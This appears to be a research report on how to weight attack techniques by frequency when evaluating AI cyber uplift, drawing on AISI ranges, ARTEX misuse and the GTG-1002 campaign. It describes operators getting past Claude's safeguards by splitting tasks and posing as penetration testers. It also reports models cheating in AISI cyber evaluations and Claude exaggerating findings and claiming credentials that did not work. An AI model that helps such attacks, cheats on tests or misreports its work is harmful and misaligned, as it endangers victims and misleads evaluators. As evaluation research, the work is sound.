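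If AI improves one step and leaves the others as they were, the other rates cancel out:

**new attack success ÷ old attack success = new rate of the step ÷ old rate of the step**

Improving a step that already works 98% of the time can raise the attack's success rate by only about 2%, because no step can work more than 100% of the time. Improving a step that works 10% of the time could raise it up to tenfold. Murray and colleagues therefore don't divide a tactic into techniques if it has a very high success rate, because the extra detail would hardly change the result.

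To bring in frequency, an evaluator can multiply a technique's relative gain by the share of attacks that use it. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Common technique | Rare technique |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that use it | 90% | 5% |
| Success rate without AI | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Success rate with AI | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Relative gain | 1% | 200% |
| **Share × relative gain** | **about 0.009** | **0.10** |

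The rare technique scores roughly 11 times as high as the common one, but weighting by frequency alone would have given the common technique 18 times the weight of the rare one.

The scores are easier to interpret as numbers of attacks. Out of 1,000 successful attacks, 900 used the common technique and 50 used the rare one. AI adds about 9 successful attacks through the common technique and 100 through the rare one.

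The result changes if the percentages refer to attempts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and no other step fails. The 900 attempts with the common technique produce 882 successes without AI and 891 with it, a gain of 9. AI triples the successes from the 50 attempts with the rare technique, but only from 5 to 15, a gain of 10.

In the second case, a frequency weight is still badly wrong, because it counts the common technique 18 times as much as the rare one when the two gains are almost equal. But the rare technique no longer has its elevenfold advantage. The published frequency data don't show which case applies, because sources such as Mandiant and Red Canary count neither successes alone nor all attempts.

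### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that improving one step doesn't change the others. In real attacks, steps often affect each other. A better-researched phishing email might capture an administrator's password instead of an ordinary employee's, making later steps easier. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models miss such effects because they treat each tactic as either a success or a failure. An attacker who gets in but leaves traces has succeeded at that step, but may fail at a later one because of those traces.

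AI may also improve many steps at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can now support attackers at several steps of an attack. These gains multiply if an attack's chance of success is the product of its steps' chances. For example, five steps that each work 85% of the time all succeed in only 44% of attacks. Making all five perfect would more than double the attack's success rate, whereas perfecting only one would raise it by about 18%. An evaluator who dismissed each step because it had little room to improve would miss most of this gain.

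Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose an attacker runs 20 commands through a command interpreter, and the attack needs all of them to work. If AI raises each command's success rate from 98% to 99%, the share of attacks in which all 20 work rises from about 67% to about 82%. That is a relative increase of more than a fifth, and multiplying it by the 90% of attacks that use the technique gives about 0.20, twice the rare technique's score. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an attacker can usually correct a failed command. Murray and colleagues also point out that a method that has worked once in an attack may be more likely to work again.

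Other complications weaken the case for the rare technique. Attackers often have several ways to reach the same goal, and Anterola and colleagues use a different formula for getting into a network by either phishing or exploiting a vulnerability:

**chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − phishing rate) × (1 − exploit rate)**

If phishing works half the time and the exploit 10% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 55% of the time. Tripling the exploit's success rate to 30% raises this to 65%, a relative gain of only 18%. An attacker who could try only one of the two would still choose phishing, so the better exploit would add nothing. Since ATT&CK lists many techniques as alternative ways to reach a tactic's goal, a technique that often fails is a bottleneck only if attackers lack a good substitute.

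The example also treats all successful attacks as equally harmful. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate and the harm per success. If each success with the common technique caused 11 times as much harm as one with the rare technique, the two would come out about equal. Evaluators would struggle to correct for this with published data, because none of Cyentia's 22 sources ranked techniques by financial losses, downtime or the number of stolen records.

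Finally, the example assumes that attackers keep choosing the same attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the resources each stage requires. If a technique that used to fail nine times out of ten began to work almost a third of the time, more attackers would probably try it. The old frequency of 5% would then understate how much the improvement matters.

### Rare because it is hard

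A technique can be rare because it is difficult. *Talking a different Language* (Derbyshire, Green and Hutchison, 2021) points out that attackers decide what to do partly based on cost. An attacker who would need months to write a working exploit may use phishing instead or give up on the target. In both cases, the frequency data don't include the attack that would have used the exploit.

Suppose 1,000 attackers would use a technique if they could, but only 50 have the skill, so 5% use it. If AI gives the skill to another 200, the share rises to 25%. A weight based on the old data would be too low, because it would reflect a lack of skill that AI has since reduced.

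Estimates of success rates have the same problem. Murray and colleagues needed to know how often each step fails, but attackers publish little about their work, and what they do reveal is usually about successful attacks. Victims can report only the attacks they detect. In some of the models, the researchers therefore set the success rate of reconnaissance and preparation at 100% and counted complete failures at these stages as fewer attempts. This is reasonable, since an attack that never gets past planning isn't launched. But someone who looked only at the success rates would conclude that AI couldn't help with preparation.

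Multiplying frequency by relative gain also gives zero for attacks that nobody attempts yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. An evaluator would have to estimate how many people would try such an attack with AI, which is much harder than estimating how far a known rate would rise.

Techniques can be rare for reasons other than difficulty, however. An attacker with a working password doesn't need a zero-day exploit, and some techniques are useful only against unusual systems. Others may look rare because the sources can't capture them. Giving techniques extra weight just because they are rare would therefore be as arbitrary as ignoring them. A better sign of difficulty is that well-funded groups use a technique and less skilled groups with similar targets don't.

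### What ten experts thought each stage would cost

Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed ten offensive security experts from Google about thirteen attacks since 2010 to find out which stages hold attackers back. The attacks were chosen for their exceptionally high impact. They include the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the theft of customer data from Marriott.

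Each expert received detailed descriptions of two attacks and estimated the days of work and direct expenses, such as hardware, that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI tools. The experts gave ranges and rated their own confidence. Seven of the attacks had estimates from two experts each. The other six had one estimate each, and a second expert commented on it anonymously.

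*Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) presents a method for estimating an attacker's costs by breaking the attack into stages. The method is useful when there are few incidents to count, because researchers can apply it without knowing how often the attack occurs.

The DeepMind researchers priced the working days at $500,000 a year and calculated each stage's share of the total. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources. The table gives each stage's average share and the percentage of total cost that an attacker would save if AI halved the cost of that stage alone. The second column probably counts the attacks in which the stage was a bottleneck.

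| Stage | Bottleneck in | Average share of cost | Saving if AI halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 attacks | 35.94% | 18.0% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | 9.6% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | 8.8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | 4.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | 4.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | 3.2% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | 1.6% |

The paper is unclear about which attacks the averages cover. Rodriguez and colleagues mention averaging "across scenarios where they were bottlenecks", but then call the figures "averages across case studies". Only the second description fits the percentages, which add up to about 100%, as shares of the same thirteen attacks should. And if the researchers had averaged only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck, every average would be at least 10%, but four of the seven are lower.

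Weaponization, the preparation of malicious code or files, was by far the most expensive stage. In the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck, it must have taken about half of all resources on average. Halving its cost would cut the total cost by 18%, so the same budget would pay for about 22% more attacks. Halving the cost of installation would cut the total by only 1.6%. Even if AI made installation free, attackers would save less than by cutting the cost of weaponization by 10%.

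These shares would change as AI improved. If AI halved the cost of weaponization, reconnaissance would become the most expensive stage, at about 23% of the new total compared with 22% for weaponization. The experts estimated costs without AI, so an evaluator can't assume the old ranking applies to attackers who already use AI.

### Common techniques and costly stages

Most of the techniques at the top of the frequency lists come later in an attack. Cyentia's ten most frequent techniques include four kinds of discovery: finding user accounts, the current user, the network settings and the running programs. Two more involve running code, two involve communicating with the compromised network or copying tools into it, and the last two are stealing passwords and logging in to other machines. None of the ten belongs to Reconnaissance or Resource Development, the tactics that cover preparation.

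Account Discovery, first on the list, can take a single built-in Windows command. Command and Scripting Interpreter, second, often means using PowerShell, which is already installed on most Windows computers. An experienced attacker needs little help to start using either. Application Layer Protocol, fourth, is also one of DeepMind's representative techniques for command and control, a stage that accounted for only 6.4% of the cost.

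Reconnaissance and weaponization together accounted for 55% of the cost, and both happen mostly outside the victim's network, where the usual sources have few sensors. An AI model that halved the cost of both would cut attackers' total cost by over a quarter, but its frequency-weighted score might hardly change.

However, the comparison depends heavily on how techniques are matched to stages. The seven-stage attack chain has no separate stage for exploring a network from the inside, and DeepMind lists "network recon" and "discover network credentials" under reconnaissance. If an evaluator also put Account Discovery, the most frequent technique on Cyentia's list, under reconnaissance, it would fall in the second most expensive stage.

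Weaponization is just as hard to match to ATT&CK. DeepMind's list for this stage includes Valid Accounts and Exploit Public-Facing Application, which ATT&CK places under Initial Access. According to Cyentia, attackers use these two techniques most often to get in, so common techniques appear in the most resource-intensive stage.

The effort a stage takes also shows little about the effort needed for any one technique within it. Logging in with a bought password is easy, while finding a new vulnerability in a public website may take months, yet both could count towards the same 35.94%. The survey supports the claim that preparation took a lot of effort in the thirteen attacks, but it can't show that rare techniques take more effort than common ones.

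### How far the survey applies to ordinary attacks

With only thirteen attacks in the sample, a single one can change an average considerably. Without SolarWinds, the average share of estimated resources for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11%. If the averages cover all thirteen attacks, this stage must account for about 97% of the estimated resources for SolarWinds. The experts gave ranges, but the published results are single averages, so readers can't tell how much the estimates varied.

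The cases are also very different from most intrusions. A team that wants to sabotage centrifuges has to build malware for that purpose. The criminals in the 2021 ransomware case used an existing tool, Cobalt Strike, and probably followed a leaked manual, so weaponization would have been a much smaller part of their work. Even within the survey, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the bottlenecks in major data breaches were spread more evenly across the stages. Haga and colleagues describe their method as most accurate for specific attacks and more limited when there are many different ways to attack. Applying the thirteen-case averages to cybercrime in general goes well beyond what the method can support.

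Google's experts may also be poor stand-ins for real attackers. They know how to write software and study systems, but may have little experience of laundering money, renting criminal infrastructure or working with unreliable partners. The assumed salary cancels out when the researchers calculate shares of labour cost, but direct expenses don't, and the researchers don't explain whether the percentages include them. If the percentages leave them out, stages in which attackers mostly buy what they need will look too cheap.

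The experts were also estimating what it would take to repeat a plan that had already worked, so they didn't have to count the targets that the original attackers had researched and abandoned or the malware that had failed in testing. Their estimates probably understate the resources that went into reconnaissance and weaponization, which would strengthen the case that preparation holds attackers back.

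A stage can also take a lot of effort without failing often. A patient government team may succeed at weaponization every time and still need months to do it. Reducing that effort would not change the team's success rate, but it would let the team run more attacks and let groups with fewer resources try. An evaluator using the survey should therefore treat the percentages as shares of effort and shouldn't put them into a formula that multiplies success rates.

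### Common techniques that often fail

Murray and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that AI could still help attackers a lot with common techniques. In their models, AI appears to give the most uplift in Execution, Impact and Initial Access, and the detailed results also place Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation in this group. Execution includes Command and Scripting Interpreter, one of the most common techniques in almost every source.

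The researchers divided the credit for uplift among the tactics using the logarithm of each tactic's relative gain. This follows from the product formula, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. With the invented numbers from the first example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 would get about 108 times as much credit as one from 0.98 to 0.99. A tactic can therefore rank highly only if the estimators thought it had much room to improve.

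Getting malicious code to run may be hard on a well-defended computer. Typing a PowerShell command is easy, but security software may block it and stop the attack at that step. So the 0.98 in the example would be far too high for an attacker facing good defences, and a very common technique could be one of the main obstacles.

But part of the uplift in Execution may come from better preparation. Some of the models fix the success rate of preparation at 100%, so Murray and colleagues represent better preparation as higher success rates in later tactics. Their example is malware that better avoids antivirus software, which would raise the success rate of Execution. DeepMind would count building that malware as weaponization, so the two papers may describe the same advantage under different headings.

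The estimates are also tentative. Nine human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. To save time, they didn't ask for new estimates of any factor already at 85% or higher, so the most reliable steps couldn't rank highly. The results support the claim that common tactics can have headroom more strongly than the claim that Execution has more headroom than other tactics.

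Among the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI models gave the largest uplift to phishing by low-skilled attackers. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalised emails and collect information about the recipients. Phishing is common even though most of the emails fail, because each attempt costs almost nothing.

How much AI can raise phishing's success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose that 1% of recipients click on a malicious link and AI doubles this to 2%. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails to 1,000 different companies, the number of companies where someone clicks rises from about 10 to about 20. If all 1,000 emails go to one large company, someone was almost certain to click anyway, so AI barely changes the attacker's chance of getting in. Frequency data would list both cases under the same technique. It also doesn't show how often attempts fail,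 so a technique that appears in 30% of incidents could have failed in 1% of attempts or in 99%.

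## When does a technique's frequency matter for AI risk?

Frequency matters most when AI lets attackers launch many more ordinary attacks, or when an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. It is a poor guide to expensive operations that depend on something few attackers have done before. Frequency figures also come from attacks that happened before AI changed the cost of attacking, so they can go out of date quickly.

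### More attacks at the same success rate

AI can increase the number of successful attacks without making any step more reliable:

**successful attacks = attempts × success rate**

Even a step that almost never fails takes up an attacker's time. If AI does the step instead, it saves that time in every attack that includes the step, so the total time saved grows with the step's frequency. If attackers use that time to make twice as many attempts and their success rate stays the same, they will have twice as many victims.

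Some attackers already use AI this way. In July 2026, the developer of ARTEX released it as a free program for authorised testing that connects AI models to existing security tools. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. ARTEX automates the slow work of listing a network's services and exploiting their weaknesses, so even small groups can run several campaigns at once. Some intrusions took less than three hours from first targeting to privileged access.

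Most attempts with ARTEX seem to fail. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda used the tool against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine, or about 4.5%. Another group tried to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments, and the security company Huntress found at least 162 break-ins, or about 7%.

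But the accounts conflict. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* puts Vapor Panda's breaches at about 140. Infosecurity Magazine says the 2,250 environments were accessed, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* mentions only attempted sign-ins. None of them compares the attackers with their own earlier campaigns, so the figures show many attempts but not how many AI added.

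A model's price also affects how many attacks people can attempt with it. The FBI found that attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they are cheap and don't resist requests framed as penetration testing. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although V4-Pro got less far in the simulation. An evaluation that tests only the strongest models on the hardest techniques would miss the risk from large numbers of cheap attempts.

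Yet frequency is the right weight for volume only if all techniques take about the same amount of work. What AI saves depends on both:

**hours saved per average attack = share of attacks that use the technique × hours of work it takes × share of those hours that AI saves**

Suppose an average attack takes 10 hours and AI could take over all the work on one of two techniques. The figures are invented:

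| | Searching the network | Writing an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that use it | 90% | 5% |
| Hours of work when attackers use it | 2 | 36 |
| Hours saved per average attack | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Either way, the average attack now takes 8.2 hours, and the same people can carry out about 22% more attacks. Frequency alone would give searching the network 18 times the weight of writing an exploit. Frequency is a more accurate weight for mass crime, where attackers repeat short, similar steps on many victims.

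Scripts also do many of the common steps already, so AI can't save much human work there. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* contrasts ARTEX with conventional tools that follow preset scans or commands. ARTEX splits an objective into tasks and uses the results so far to decide what to do next. Much of the time it saves may therefore come from choosing the next step, which a count of techniques doesn't record.

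### Techniques an autonomous agent can't do without

A step that is easy for a human may stop an AI agent. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. For example, an experienced attacker can easily open a remote desktop session. An agent that can't, and has no other way to reach the next machine, will fail every attack that requires moving between machines, even if it is excellent at finding new vulnerabilities.

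For a technique that an agent can't perform at all, frequency sets a ceiling:

**highest possible success rate = 1 − share of attacks that need the technique**

If an agent can't perform a technique that 90% of attacks need, it can complete at most 10% of attacks. If it can't perform one that only 5% need, it could still complete up to 95%. Frequency is the right weight here because lacking the first technique rules out 18 times as many attacks as lacking the second.

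The published figures count the attacks that used a technique, which may be more than the number that needed it. Attackers used a command interpreter in 45.9% of Mandiant's cases, so an agent's inability to use one would rule out at most that share of the attacks, and a smaller share if the agent could reach the same goals another way.

The ceiling also disappears once the agent can perform the technique, so it is better to treat common techniques as a minimum requirement than to award points for them. A model that fails at one probably can't carry out most attacks alone, but a model that passes may still fail for other reasons.

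### Where models got stuck on the UK ranges

AISI's cyber ranges allow a partial test of this argument. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and around 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database. Stealing passwords and logging in to other machines are also among the ten most frequent techniques in Cyentia's comparison.

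AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete attack, in April 2026. AISI has since tested newer models and built a harder range, Zero Energy:

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 steps on average, finished in 3 of 10 runs |
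| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished in 6 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Never finished |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished in all 11 uninterrupted runs |
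| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished in all 12 runs |

Small improvements in routine steps could explain much of the progress on The Last Ones. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finishes 3 runs in 10 would succeed at about 96% of steps, and one that finishes 6 in 10 would succeed at about 98%. But real steps differ in difficulty, and models tend to stall at particular points. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress.

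AISI can't tell from the number of completed steps whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. Only a missing skill would support the minimum-requirement argument. If planning is the problem, more tasks on common techniques won't reveal it. The ranges also start after the attacker has network access, so they don't test phishing.

Cooling Tower provides the best support for the argument. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI couldn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Any skill it had with that equipment was useless until it could get through the IT part.

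Tests by the evaluation company Irregular also suggest that separate skills aren't enough for a full attack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once, but its success rate on full-attack scenarios averaged only 59%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because solving a challenge once is easier than solving it consistently.

The argument doesn't cover Zero Energy. AISI planted no route through this network and gave it stronger defences. To get past them, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling this work "original and experimental security research", which AISI hadn't seen from earlier models.

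GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the older GPT-5.5 could sometimes finish The Last Ones. Sol probably had the routine skills, so the difference may have been the ability to invent new methods, which have no past frequency to use as a weight.

The result doesn't show that these models can break into any well-defended company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and one of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, so a model that finished a range may not have done every step as intended.

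### What AI did in the GTG-1002 campaign

A real case supports the idea that ordinary techniques are enough for a largely automated attack. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

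The operators split the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless separately. They also told the model that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. The work was divided as follows:

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several networks at once and looked for weaknesses | Gave general direction |
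| Exploitation | Wrote and tested attack code | Approved the attack |
| Credentials and movement through the network | Extracted credentials and tested what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Data collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to steal |
| Documentation | Recorded the whole attack | None |

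Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. If the operators still had to do the other 10–20% for each attack, they could run five to ten times as many attacks with the same effort, even if the AI were no better than a human at any step.

The estimate is hard to check because the report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as server addresses, that outside investigators could compare with their own records. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which would count thousands of small AI actions but give little weight to a human's choice of target. Anthropic could also see only activity in Claude, so it would have missed any work the operators did elsewhere.

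The AI was less reliable than the percentage suggests. It exaggerated findings, claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which would have used up some of the time they saved. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group mostly used ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for exploiting databases. Its own programming went mainly into connecting these tools to the AI. An evaluation suite that left out such routine methods would have missed most of what the campaign required. But frequency weights wouldn't have captured what was new about the campaign, which was that the group had automated the coordination of common techniques.

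### How many targets an improvement could reach

Frequency can also indicate how many organisations an improvement in AI would put at risk. A better method for attacking a rare industrial controller threatens few sites. But Mandiant found that attackers exploited a public-facing application in 27.7% of its cases, so an AI system that became better at this could probably attack many organisations.

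But how often attackers used a technique in the past depends on where they thought it was worth looking. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding weaknesses in neglected systems, such as supplier portals, mobile app servers and old services. Many of these were presumably already vulnerable, but few attackers would have spent days checking them by hand.

### Attackers change methods when costs change

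Frequency weights become less accurate when AI makes a rare method cheap, because attackers can switch to it. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore want to keep updating the attacks in their cost index. Consumer price indexes have the same problem when shoppers switch to cheaper goods but statisticians keep tracking the same set of goods.

A small example with invented figures shows the size of the error. Suppose attackers can enter a network by phishing, at a cost of $1,000, or with an exploit, at a cost of $10,000, and 95% choose phishing. The average entry costs $1,450. AI then lowers the cost of the exploit to $500:

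| | Average cost of entry | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,450 | – |
| After AI, with the old frequencies | $975 | 33% |
| After AI, if all attackers switch to the exploit | $500 | 66% |

The old frequencies capture only half of the saving. New data would correct this, but only after attackers had switched. Some would keep phishing out of habit, or because the exploit didn't work on their targets, so the true saving would lie between that half and the full amount.

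Costs may already be changing this much for some kinds of research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These prices exclude what an attacker would have to spend to get around the models' safeguards and reach the network.

Data on attacks arrive much more slowly than attackers adopt new tools. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. The 2026 editions of the Mandiant, Red Canary and Picus reports cover attacks in 2025, so their figures don't include any use of ARTEX.

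Models also improve between reports. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. The measure covers narrow tasks in undefended test systems, so attackers' real abilities may have grown more slowly.

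Measured shifts in attackers' methods can also be unrelated to AI. Picus's 2026 report recorded a 38% drop in ransomware, which news coverage attributed to attackers' preference for quiet data theft. An evaluator who treated this drop, or the unexplained surge in Modify Registry, as an effect of AI would be guessing.

The link with AI is much clearer for some recent activity. The Vanguard USA describes ARTEX agents stealing credentials for AI services, as recorded by Amazon's decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. If this made credential theft more common, AI would be the cause, but partly because access to AI had become worth stealing, so the higher frequency wouldn't show that AI had made the technique easier.

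None of these examples gives a technique's share of attacks before and after attackers adopted AI. There is good evidence that attackers use AI and adapt their operations to it, but it doesn't yet show how much technique frequencies have changed. An incident-response company could measure this by comparing ARTEX intrusions with other intrusions from the same months. Using the same months would avoid year-to-year differences caused by new detection rules, although groups that use ARTEX may also prefer different targets.

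### Mass crime, autonomous attacks and rare operations

A technique's frequency is most informative for mass crime, because criminals who attack hundreds of organisations repeat many of the same steps and AI can multiply their attempts. Evaluators should still combine frequency with how much work each step takes, and should test the cheap models that these attackers prefer. Recent data on the same kind of attacker are better than a general ranking of techniques.

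For **fully autonomous attacks**, frequency shows which techniques an agent most needs to be able to perform. Failing at a common technique matters more than failing at one that few attacks need. The evaluator should also test the agent on complete attacks.

Frequency is most misleading for rare, expensive operations that could do great harm. Sabotaging an industrial plant may depend on one piece of malware that has no equivalent in the incident data, so evaluators who weight by frequency could miss a model that makes such an attack affordable for many more groups.

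But a serious attack doesn't always need a rare technique. GTG-1002 used ordinary tools against government agencies and major technology companies. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Help Net Security reports that he also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Common techniques may be all an AI agent needs against networks like those.

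## What could be used instead of frequency, or alongside it?

An evaluator could weight each technique by the harm that AI might add through it, but most of the estimates this requires don't exist. For most evaluations, it is better not to combine the results into one score. The evaluator can instead report the results by tactic, put frequency data beside them, and check whether the conclusions hold under different weights.

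The main options compare as follows:

| Option | What it needs | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite weight | Four estimates for each technique | Moves weight to techniques through which AI could add the most harm | Errors multiply, and a single zero removes a technique |
| Risk models (Murray and colleagues) | Numbers of attackers and attempts, success rates and losses | Expresses AI's effect as losses per year | Relies on expert guesses, mostly about tactics, not techniques |
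| Bayesian network (Jackson and colleagues) | Probabilities for many combinations of conditions | Lets AI's effect depend on defences and other conditions | Has no standard way to turn test results into probabilities |
| Frequency with thin detection (*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*) | Counts of attackers and of data sources for detection | Raises techniques that defenders may miss | Measures gaps in defence, not uplift |
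| No single weight | Enough tasks for each tactic | Keeps a model's strengths and weaknesses visible | Doesn't rank models |

### A composite weight

A composite weight multiplies frequency by three other factors:

**weight = frequency × headroom × AI's expected effect × harm**

Frequency here is the share of successful attacks that use the technique. Headroom is the largest possible relative gain in the technique's success rate. A technique that works half the time could at most double its successes, so its headroom is 1, and one that works 20% of the time has a headroom of 4. AI's expected effect is the share of that possible gain that a model would produce if it could do the evaluation's tasks reliably. Harm is the average loss from a successful attack.

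Suppose that 20% of successful attacks use a type of exploit that works 20% of the time, and that AI could close a quarter of the gap to 100%. The exploit would then work 40% of the time, twice as often as before. If each successful attack costs the victim $2 million, the weight is 0.2 × 4 × 0.25 × $2 million, or $400,000. This is the extra loss that AI would cause through the exploit for every attack that succeeds today, assuming attackers make the same number of attempts.

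That is much closer to uplift than frequency is. But weighting all 227 techniques this way would require 908 estimates, and the published sources provide only some of the frequencies.

Errors in the factors also multiply. If all four factors were double their true values, the weight would be 16 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel out, so if each factor is typically off by 2x, the weight is typically off by 4x, and the ratio between two such weights by about 7x. In the earlier example, the rare technique scored 11 times as high as the common one, which is not far beyond this margin.

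Errors of this size are realistic. When Murray and colleagues looked up the average ransom payment, they found about $550,000 in one source and $3.9 million in another. The two figures cover different periods and probably different victims, but an evaluator would have to choose one or estimate a value in between.

A zero in any factor gives the technique a weight of zero, regardless of the other three. Each factor can be zero for a bad reason:

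- **Frequency** is zero if the sources can't detect the technique.
- **Headroom** is zero if a step never fails, even if it takes months of work that AI could save.
- **AI's expected effect** is zero if current models can't help, even if the next generation could.
- **Harm** is zero if the evaluator counts only the damage done by the step itself. Reading a company's staff list hurts nobody until the attacker uses it.

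Adding the factors instead would prevent this, but the sum wouldn't measure anything in particular, and a technique that AI can't improve could still score highly because it is common. It is better to give each uncertain factor a range and use zero only when there is good evidence for it.

### Estimating the harm of whole attacks

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, estimate similar factors for whole attacks instead of single techniques:

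**yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × harm per success**

Their nine scenarios are phishing by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, phishing to steal and resell access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and state espionage. They favoured attacks that have been common, so frequency affects which attacks they model but not how much each step counts.

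For ransomware against small companies, the researchers assume that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Without AI, 6.4% of attempts succeed and each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. One advantage of a dollar estimate is that others can check it against known totals. The researchers calculated that if every member of a ransomware operation earned as much as these groups' members, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year worldwide. The company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

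This approach would give Discovery less weight than frequency does. Four of Cyentia's ten most frequent techniques are types of discovery, but Murray and colleagues estimate that Discovery already succeeds 85% of the time in this scenario. Perfecting it would raise the success rate of the whole attack by at most 18%, and their rule was not to ask how much AI would help with steps this reliable. The chance that Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, and Impact all succeed is about 36%. The chance that the remaining steps, which include getting in, all succeed must therefore be only about 18%, so they have far more room for improvement.

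To estimate AI's effect, the researchers linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid rewards for. Experts estimated what each factor would be if a model could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part.

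These experts expected AI's effect to grow unevenly. For Initial Access, they thought a model that solved only the easier tasks would hardly help, while one that could exploit real vulnerabilities might bring the success rate close to 100%. An evaluator who fixed AI's expected effect at today's level could therefore be badly wrong after a single new release.

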